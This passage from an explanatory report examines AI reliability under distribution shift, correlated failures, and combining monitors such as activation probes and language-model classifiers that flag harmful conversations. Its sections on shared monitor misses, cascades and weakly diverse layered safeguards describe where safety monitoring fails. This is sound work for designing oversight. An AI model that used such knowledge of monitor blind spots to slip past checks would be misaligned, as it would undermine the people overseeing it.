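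Bai and Jin extend the method to some distribution shifts by giving more weight to labelled cases of kinds that are more common in use than in the labelled set. If novel scans made up 0.1% of the labelled cases and 10% of those in use, each would count 100 times. But weighting can't correct for novel scans if the labelled cases include none.

### Confident errors under shift

A confidence threshold can prove too strict or too lenient when inputs change. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that a system may abstain too often or answer inputs from outside its training distribution. Unnecessary abstentions waste a radiologist's time, and answering when the system should abstain lets errors through.

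How a deployer measures confidence also matters. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the confidence that two small models stated in words with their internal probabilities on degraded images. The internal probabilities contained information about errors that the stated confidence lacked. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes a model's probabilities less extreme, didn't help in the study because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original probabilities don't.

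In *SciPredict* (2026), language models had to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were often highly confident in wrong predictions, and their confidence didn't show which predictions to trust.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that a predicted range can become too wide to inform a decision even when its guarantee holds, and that the system then needs a reliable way to abstain.

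This weakens the third premise for B. A hospital can avoid using B on images from an unfamiliar make of scanner, because the record lists the make. To identify images of an unfamiliar disease, the hospital would have to rely on B's confidence or on a novelty detector, and even good detectors miss many novel images.

### Weighting errors by harm

Multiplying each region's term in the average-risk sum by the average harm from an error there accounts for severity and makes the total the expected harm per input.

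Suppose an error on a novel input does k times as much harm as any other error, and w is the share of inputs that are novel. A's extra errors on hard inputs add 0.075 × 0.08 = 0.006 to expected harm, and B's extra errors on novel inputs add 0.30 × k × w. The two systems do equal expected harm when w = 2%/k. If errors on novel inputs are four times as harmful as other errors, A is better when more than 0.5% of inputs are novel. If they are half as harmful, that threshold rises to 4%.

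Errors on novel inputs can do less harm than errors on familiar ones. Missing a faint tumour on a familiar kind of scan could lead to a death, while errors on images from an unfamiliar scanner might be so obvious that a radiologist would ignore them. The buyer therefore needs to estimate the harm that remains after the people who use the system's output have had a chance to catch the error.

Severity also affects which cases to hand over. If errors on novel inputs do four times the usual harm, A's 5% error rate on them justifies a radiologist's reading, since 5% × 4 is more than 8%. Bai and Jin's method can account for such differences because it works with any bounded loss. In their drug discovery example, the loss is the money wasted developing a compound that doesn't work. They show that, with enough data, a deployer with a fixed limit on total expected loss gets the most benefit by ranking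 cases on the ratio of expected loss to the benefit of answering.

### Many copies failing at once

If 1,000 copies of a system each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, about 10 fail per day, with a standard deviation of about 3. A support team that can handle 25 failures a day should go decades without falling behind. If the failures instead come from a single event that stops every copy at once, about every 100 days, the average is still 10 failures a day, but the team faces 1,000 on the day of the event.

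Most real cases lie between these extremes. If N copies each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures, the standard deviation of the daily total is

√( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

With 1,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.01 raises it from about 3 to about 10.

This is a reason to prefer A if novel inputs tend to arrive together, as they would if many hospitals installed the same new scanner in one month. Hard inputs can also cluster, for example during an epidemic. The buyer should ask what could cause many copies to receive inputs they handle badly on the same day.

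### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025 caused this kind of failure even though Waymo's cars could usually handle a dark traffic signal. A car that asks for confirmation waits until a remote worker answers, so asking is a form of abstention. All the cars depended on the same group of workers.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service.

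The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a report by the county transportation authority (SFCTA) on a March 2026 hearing, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to confuse stops with cars, since only 829 cars were operating. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA says someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

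A few of the stops did far more harm than the rest. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Firefighters had to move another car at the substation where the power cut began. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes its records undercount the problem, but says the cars' effects are hard to separate from the power cut's.

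The failures came when the city's emergency operators were unusually busy, receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day. They also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

A queue can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. If 12 requests arrive each minute and workers can answer only 10, then after an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 12 minutes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith suggested that managing such a queue poorly could make delays longer. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent.

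Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem. A table of error rates by region would not have revealed it either, because the failure depended on the size of the fleet and the number of remote workers. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars.

The event only partly supports the premise that the mix can change without warning, because some signals were dark by noon and firefighters went to the substation at 2:18 p.m., hours before the requests surged. A company counting dark signals could have acted earlier. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. SFMTA argues that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are foreseeable, even if companies call them "edge cases", and that the risk grows with the size of the fleet.

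Handing scans over to people could fail in the same way at a hospital that uses B. If novel inputs rise from 2% to 10%, the scans it should hand over rise from 200 to 1,000 per 10,000, while the number for A stays at 800. The hospital may have chosen B because it seemed to need fewer radiologists. If it has only enough for 300 of these scans per 10,000, it would fall behind once novel inputs passed 3%.

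### Whether people can predict where AI systems err

A supervisor who can check only some outputs has to guess which ones are likely to be wrong. People often base that guess on what they would find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no worse on the problems that more people got wrong. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. The model is old, but the expectations the experiment measured may have changed less.

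In another of their experiments, feedback didn't fully correct these expectations. Participants chose between a person and an AI system for 60 maths tasks and saw the result each time. The tasks came in two labelled sets. The AI system succeeded 66% of the time on both, while people succeeded 78% of the time on one and 23% on the other. The best policy was to use the AI system only for the set on which people did worse. But 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both sets when it had a name and a human-like style, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

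*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. A radiologist who has seen B read faint tumours well may therefore trust it too much on scans from a new machine.

A more capable model can be worse in use if people misjudge where it will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 judgments about whether a model's answer to one question changed people's expectations about another. They used these to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 had the best match when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, because people would be overconfident about it. With the heavier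 weighting, scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the estimates came from predicted beliefs. Still, they suggest that the severity of errors and people's expectations can together reverse a ranking.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may accept AI errors unlike their own if they can learn when to expect them. In the study, 577 participants saw an AI tool make errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams it drew, then bid for the chance to use it. They bid an average of $0.23 after seeing errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard tasks, which was not a significant difference. The number of errors mattered more, with average bids of $0.27 after one error in ten tasks and $0.21 after five.

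Experts can sometimes predict a system's errors better than its confidence does. In *SciPredict*, models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. A supervisor's sense of difficulty therefore helps on some tasks but not others, and a deployer can check this by comparing supervisors' predictions with actual errors.

### Supervising each system

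*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to explain the value of knowing where a system is reliable. Half of the bridge's spans are a safe 2 metres long and half are a dangerous 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate only 6 metres should avoid the bridge if the spans are hidden, but could use the short ones if they were visible. In the model, people may be slow to learn by experience which parts are reliable, so a deployer should give supervisors the measured error rates by region.

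Supervisors also need a way to find errors they don't expect. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge and often admit ignorance there, while language models can be confidently wrong about almost anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human reviewers may struggle to spot errors that don't resemble human ones.

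Checking a random sample helps because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the errors are. A hospital that checked 500 of every 10,000 outputs from B would expect to find three or four errors on novel scans if the mix of scans matched the test, and 17 or 18 if the novel share rose to 10%. If the radiologists checked only scans that looked difficult to them, they might miss the increase.

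## Combining monitors that miss different inputs

Radiologists who check a random sample of outputs see only a few, but a second AI system can check them all. A *monitor* is a component that checks inputs or outputs and flags the dangerous ones. It can *miss* a dangerous case or raise a *false alarm* on a harmless one. Splitting inputs between two systems leaves each input with only one of them. If two monitors both check every input, a dangerous input gets past them only when both miss it, which reliability engineers call a *coincident failure*.

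### The joint miss rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of dangerous inputs that two monitors miss. If the misses were independent, both monitors would miss a share p₁p₂. The general formula is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the monitors' misses. To derive it, score each monitor 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch on every dangerous input. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the scores is that average minus p₁p₂. It also equals ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

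The rate at which both monitors miss an input can't exceed the better monitor's miss rate, but it can be much lower. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. The errors would coincide 0.5% of the time if they were independent, but could coincide up to 5% of the time if they weren't.

When misses are rare, even a weak correlation between two monitors greatly increases the share of dangerous inputs that both miss. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of dangerous inputs. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.1, both will miss 0.109%, about eleven times as many. The second monitor is still useful because it catches 89% of what the first one misses, but an operator who assumed independence would expect 99%.

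### Why separately built programs fail together

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some safety-critical systems ran several programs written by separate teams and combined their outputs by voting. This practice, called *N-version programming*, relied on the teams' mistakes being independent.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why they usually aren't. Imagine a large population of programs written to the same specification, and let θ be the share of them that fail on a given input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

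joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice programs fail together more often than this, even if their programmers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

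The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In an example with invented difficulties for the inputs, programs failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs on average, and no input caused more than 10% of them to fail. A majority vote among five programs reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if failures had been independent, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold. On any input where more than half of the population of programs fails, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

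Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, so the variance becomes a covariance:

joint failure rate = (average of θ for method 1) × (average of θ for method 2) + covariance of the two

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts. *Forced diversity* is an attempt to achieve this, in which a higher authority requires teams to work differently from each other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that in the original model, the teams could work as they chose, and any diversity arose naturally.

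### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

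Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, and the reported statistics imply that only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, but whenever the second failed, the first did too.

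Redundancy would still have helped these programs. According to the published counts, the average program failed on about 702 of the million tests, while the average pair failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on about 0.4. No more than eight programs failed on any test, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right on every test. Knight and Leveson warned against concluding that N-version programming doesn't work.

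The experiment used one short program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Cai and colleagues later found far fewer coincident failures when programmers had better training and a stable specification, as Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*.

### System A and System B as monitors

Suppose A and B are now monitors, and the inputs in the running example are all dangerous. Each monitor misses 99 of every 10,000. The table shows how many both monitors in a pair would miss if their misses are independent within each region. An A-type monitor is a separate product with A's miss rates. A second copy of A would miss the same 99 inputs as the first.

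| Region | Dangerous inputs | Missed by A and B | Missed by two A-type monitors | Missed by two B-type monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Familiar but hard | 800 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Novel | 200 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 25.0 |

The mixed pair misses 0.055% of dangerous inputs, compared with 0.085% for two A-type monitors and 0.25% for two B-type ones. Although its monitors have different failure regions, they both miss the same input more than five times as often as they would if their misses were independent over all inputs (0.0098%). A correlation of only about 0.05 between their misses accounts for the difference.

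The positive correlation comes from the routine inputs, which are easy for both monitors. Each monitor misses 90 of the 1,000 difficult inputs. If those misses were independent, we would expect 8.1 joint misses, but there are only 5.5, so the pair does better on these inputs than independent monitors would. An evaluator could therefore report a negative correlation from the difficult inputs alone and a positive one from the full mix, even though both contain the same 5.5 joint misses.

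Assuming independence within each region is probably optimistic, because inputs in a region also vary in difficulty. Suppose all of A's and B's misses on familiar-but-hard inputs fall in the same quarter of that region. A then misses 40% of that quarter and B misses 10%. This raises their joint misses in the region from 2 to 8 and their total joint misses from 5.5 to 11.5, which is worse than the table's figure for two A-type monitors.

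### False alarms, votes and cascades

Flagging an input if either monitor flags it lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate becomes f₁ + f₂ minus the share of harmless inputs that both monitors flag. Correlation between the monitors' false alarms therefore lowers the combined false alarm rate, whereas correlation between their misses raises the combined miss rate.

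Suppose A and B each flag 1% of harmless inputs, independently of each other, and 1,000 of every million inputs are dangerous. Adding B to A reduces misses from about 10 to about 0.6 per million inputs. It also raises false alarms from about 10,000 to about 20,000, so the operator reviews over 1,000 more harmless inputs for each extra dangerous one caught. That may be reasonable if a miss could kill someone, but not if every flag blocks an ordinary user's request.

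The operator could also lower A's threshold until A alone flags 2% of harmless inputs. A fair comparison sets the pair against a single monitor that raises the same number of false alarms. If A would catch as many dangerous inputs at the lower threshold as the pair does, B isn't worth buying.

Requiring both monitors to agree before acting nearly eliminates false alarms but roughly doubles misses. A majority vote among three monitors can reduce both.

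| Rule | Dangerous inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.99% | 1% |
| Flag if A or B flags | 0.055% | 1.99% |
| Flag only if A and B both flag | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| Majority vote of two A-type monitors and one B-type | 0.19% | 0.03% |

The last column assumes independent false alarms, which is unlikely in practice. A novelist's question about poisons might set off all three monitors.

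In a *cascade*, a cheap monitor checks every input and passes only some of them to a more expensive one. This saves money, but the second monitor can't correct mistakes on inputs it never receives, such as a dangerous input that the first monitor confidently cleared. The cascade therefore works well only if the first monitor's confidence is low on most of the inputs it would get wrong, which may not be the case when inputs are novel.

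### Activation probes with language-model classifiers

Chatbot developers often combine two kinds of monitor. One is a second language model instructed to classify each conversation. The other is an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal state. A probe takes very little computation to run because the chatbot has already produced that state.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, many of them real conversations. When each monitor was set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Based on these rates alone, the two together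 could catch anywhere from 55% to 98% if either could raise a flag, depending on how much their misses overlapped.

The researchers built a cascade that passed conversations with middling probe scores to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's. The cascade did better than either monitor alone for the same computing budget. Adding a language model that was weaker than the probe also improved the results, which suggests that the two make different errors.

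A probe can resemble System B. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing designs trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over a whole text can miss a short dangerous passage in a long harmless document, so one of the team's new designs uses the highest scores instead. Training on long inputs gave similar results but took more than ten times the resources.

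The team also tested a cascade that accepted the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and used Gemini 2.5 Flash otherwise. The cascade could miss fewer dangerous requests than the language model alone while using that model on fewer than 10% of inputs. One version had a lower overall error than the language model at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The test data differed from the training data in several ways, including length, so the result is relevant to an operator who expects novel inputs, but it doesn't show what happens on new kinds of input that the probe confidently misjudges.

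Reading a model's internal state doesn't by itself make errors independent. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same statements, once through the models' text answers and once through probes of their internal states. Both members of a pair accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time with text answers and 9.1% with probes. This improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, as the correlation between errors was slightly higher with probes (0.28) than with text answers (0.25).

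*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) examined seven safeguards for language models and found no pair that was measurably more diverse than its baseline.

### Votes among clinical models

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. It also had four fixed groups of three models vote on the answers. All three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions when they had no reference material, and on 6.5% when they had passages retrieved from a radiology website. A clinician who treated unanimity as a sign of safety would have had no warning of these errors.

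For comparison, the 34 models averaged 73.5% accuracy without reference material. Three models with that accuracy would all be wrong on only about 1.9% of questions if they erred independently, and on some of those they would give different wrong answers. This is only a rough guide, because the members of the four groups may have been better or worse than average.

Every model received the same retrieved passages, so a misleading passage could have affected all three voters. But the difference between 5.9% and 6.5% is about one question in 200, too small to tell whether retrieval caused more shared errors.

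Voting also gave lower accuracy than using the best member of the group alone. Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests this happens partly because many models fail on the same questions. On the 15 most dangerous questions, between 53% and 97% of the 34 models chose an answer that could plausibly lead to serious harm. Adding more models to the vote wouldn't help on such questions if most of them chose the same wrong answer. A hospital would do better to identify these questions and send them to a specialist.

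### Programs written by AI agents

AI models can now write dozens of versions of a program cheaply, so researchers have repeated the earlier experiments with them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, combining 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

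Many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different companies' agents had written them in different languages. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 tests, and a majority vote among three failed on an average of 131. These averages exaggerate the typical benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Of the single programs, 56% never failed, compared with 68% of the three-program votes. Voting couldn't help when two of the three programs had the same circle mistake.

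Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more varied tasks. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages and discarded those that failed basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs passed every test for their problem. Taking a majority vote raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. The improvement was less than half of what independent failures would have given, and only about a quarter when all five programs came from the same model. Prompting the models differently made almost no difference.

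Programs also seemed to fail together more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size. The researchers' score for shared failures rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But much of that increase may come from there being about twice as many edge-case tests, because the score is the correlation multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests, so it rises with more tests even if the correlation stays the same.

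Almeida and colleagues found stronger evidence that different methods can complement each other. They paired AI-written programs with programs that people had submitted to a contest website before AI coding tools existed. A pair failed only if both programs failed. On one of three problems, they compared pairs made from programs that failed on about 1 in 10,000 tests when used alone. Pairing two human programs reduced failures by a factor of 168, pairing two AI programs by 3,345, and pairing one of each by 6,342. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 10,000. In some of the groups they tested on this problem, mixed pairs failed even less often than independence would predict, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

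The advantage varied with the problem. On another problem, where single programs failed on about 1 in 100,000 tests, the mixed pair reduced failures by a factor of 407. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 100,000. These results also assume that someone can tell which of the two outputs is right. This matters less for monitors, because the operator can act on a flag from either one.

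### Whether errors converge as models improve

Companies train language models on much of the same text, so the models' errors could become more alike as they improve. AI weather models trained on shared data already tend to err on the same events. Gorbett and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of language models, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, as evidence that errors become more correlated as capability rises. Goel and colleagues corrected for agreement expected by chance.

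Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that when models wrote programs, the stronger ones had failure patterns more distinct from those of other models, while pairs of weak models shared the most failures. Programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both results could be right. Models might converge on the same wrong answers to exam questions while making more distinct mistakes in code.

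Two monitors can miss fewer dangerous inputs together even as their misses become more correlated. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous inputs, and that their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Together they miss 3.7%. If better models halve each miss rate but raise the correlation to 0.5, the pair misses 2.6%. But the second monitor now catches only 48% of the first one's misses, down from 63%.

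People often choose models from different companies so that they will fail independently, but this seems to help only a little. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The rate at which both models accepted a false statement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a much larger difference than between same-family and different-family pairs.

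### Choosing a second monitor

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that independence is a property of a pair of systems and that buyers must measure it on the pair. Two companies can have no financial or managerial connection and still build on the same base model or train on the same public data. Separate test reports don't show how often two systems miss the same input. If two vendors each report a miss rate of 0.99%, the rate at which both systems miss the same input could be anything from 0 to 0.99%.

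The buyer should therefore run both monitors on the same dangerous inputs and count those that both miss. The monitor that misses the fewest inputs alone may not be the best partner. Suppose a hospital already uses A, and a third vendor's monitor misses 3% of routine dangerous inputs and 2% of the others. Alone, the third monitor misses 2.9%, almost three times as many as B. But A and the third monitor together miss only 0.021%, compared with 0.055% for A and B. The third monitor does better than B on hard and novel inputs, and A catches nearly all the routine ones. If the third monitor raises no more false alarms than B, it is the better choice.

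Ghanem suggests measuring a monitor's miss rate on errors made by the AI system it checks, and on errors from an independent source. If the first rate is higher, the monitor shares some of the system's blind spots.

Buyers with few labelled cases can still reject some pairs of monitors. Gorbett and colleagues give both monitors a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both monitors accept both statements, they share an error, and buyers can tell this without knowing which statement is true. The check can't find cases where both monitors accept the false statement and reject the true one, so passing it is weak evidence of independence.

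Another way to narrow the list is to compare how candidate models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers that 38 models gave to the same open-ended prompts. Answers that compress much better together than separately share more structure. After correcting for length and character frequency, they found that models whose answers shared less structure chose the same wrong answers somewhat less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Votes among five models selected this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes among equally capable models. The link was modest, so a buyer could use it to make a shortlist but would still have to count the inputs that the models miss together.

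Even that count has limits when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence at the failure rates that life-critical software needs. A buyer who needs such low rates shouldn't multiply the two miss rates and present the result as the pair's reliability.

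The buyer should also count joint misses separately for each region, because the best pair of monitors depends on the share of dangerous inputs in each one. B is a better addition to A than a second A-type monitor only if novel inputs make up less than 4% of dangerous inputs. At 10%, A and B together miss about 20 of every 10,000 dangerous inputs, while two A-type monitors miss about 11.

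## Evidence needed to show where each system fails

The comparisons so far treat the error rates of A and B in each region as known. A buyer has to estimate them, and an ordinary test contains few examples of rare kinds of input. A random test of 1,000 inputs contains only about 20 novel ones. A has a 36% chance of getting all of these right, which could persuade a buyer that it never fails on novel inputs.

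### How many tests a region needs

A system with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without a failure. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. A buyer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, an estimate statisticians call the rule of three. After 20 tests without a failure, this limit is still about 15%.

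| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed in the region, with no failures | Random inputs needed if the region is 8% of the mix | If it is 2% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 375 | 1,500 | 300,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,750 | 15,000 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 37,500 | 150,000 | 30 million |

A single failure raises the number of tests required in the bottom row from 3,000 to about 4,700, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs a true error rate well below the limit. A system whose rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing without a failure, compared with 74% for one whose rate is a tenth of the limit.

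The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a supplier tests a system on ten scans from each of 300 patients. If the system tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the supplier learns little more than it would from testing one scan per patient.

### Testing by region

A buyer can avoid most of the tests that random sampling would require by deciding in advance how many inputs to take from each region. Splitting 1,000 tests evenly among the three regions shrinks the margin of error on B's error rate for novel inputs from about 21 percentage points to about 5, and the margin on A's rate for hard inputs from about 7 points to about 3.

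An even split leaves too few routine inputs, though. If a system gets all 333 of them right, its error rate there could still be 0.9%. Routine inputs are 90% of the mix, so this uncertainty alone is almost as large as either system's average risk. The most precise estimate of average risk comes from making the number of tests in each region proportional to

(share of inputs in the region) × √(e × (1 − e))

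where e is the error rate there. For B this means about 560 routine inputs, 250 hard ones and 190 novel ones. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 3,800 random inputs. The buyer has to guess the error rates first, but a small pilot test is usually enough for that. Once the rates are known, the buyer can combine them with any mix of inputs.

The gain can disappear when the test is large or the regions are poorly chosen. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compared sampling by group with random sampling on credit-default data. Sampling by group had about a fifth less error with 200 labelled cases, but no advantage with 600 or more.

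### Testing both systems on the same inputs

To count the inputs on which both systems fail, the buyer has to run both on the same inputs. This also prevents one system from looking better because it got an easier sample.

Joint failures are rare, so measuring them takes more tests than measuring either system's own error rate. If A and B fail independently within each region, both fail on 1.75% of novel inputs. About 570 novel inputs would produce ten joint failures, enough for a rough estimate. Getting ten on hard inputs would take about 4,000 tests.

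If the two monitors fail independently on routine inputs, their joint failure rate is one in a million, and showing that the rate is that low would take about three million tests. If the buyer runs 3,000 tests and sees no joint failure, the true rate could still be 0.1%. That would add 9 joint failures per 10,000 inputs, more than the 5.5 that the earlier calculation gave for all regions together. A claim that two monitors almost never miss the same routine input therefore depends mostly on assuming independence.

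### Accuracy as a surface

Three regions are a simplification. A real buyer might sort scans by scanner, age band, angle and sex, which gives hundreds of combinations. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards certification*, a project with Airbus, that the data needed to cover an input space grow exponentially with the number of features. Their example is a network with 26 features that predicts structural failures in aircraft. Even if each feature had only two possible values, there would be about 67 million combinations.

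Lacasa and colleagues suggest Latin hypercube sampling when inputs come from a simulator or an experiment. For 100 tests, this means dividing each feature's range into 100 slices and using each slice once. The tests cover the full range of each feature, but only a tiny share of the combinations.

An older approach estimates accuracy for attribute combinations with few tests by using results from similar combinations. *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021) describes a method that keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each combination. The method smooths these ranges with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar combinations tend to have similar accuracy. It then selects the next input for a person to label from the combination whose accuracy is most uncertain.

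In tests on four image classifiers, either publicly available or purpose-built, with up to 4,096 combinations of attributes, average accuracy was reasonably high, but accuracy on the worst tenth of combinations was extremely low. With 2,000 labelled images, smoothing reduced the squared error of the accuracy estimates for the 50 worst combinations by 23% to 54%, compared with estimating each combination separately. In three of the four cases, separate estimates were worse than assuming the same accuracy for every combination, because most combinations had so few images.

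Smoothing is least reliable for novel inputs. If a test contains no scans from a new make of scanner, the method will estimate B's accuracy on them from its results on other scanners, and the estimated error rate might be close to 2.5% when the real one is 35%. The method also picks inputs from an existing pool, so it can't select a kind that the pool lacks. A buyer can use it to fill in gaps between tested combinations, but should mark combinations with no tests as unknown.

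### Searching for weak subgroups

If nobody knows which attributes matter, a program can search many attributes for groups with high error rates. The more groups it tries, the more likely it is to find one that looks bad by chance. With 41 unrelated attributes and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a method called JANUS for checking such findings. The evaluator first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test cases into two halves. In one half, the evaluator compares error rates between cases with and without each property, then repeats the comparison after shuffling the yes and no labels at random. The shuffled versions, called decoys, show how large a gap chance alone can produce. If few decoys match a property's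 gap, the evaluator tests that property on the other half, where the gap must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

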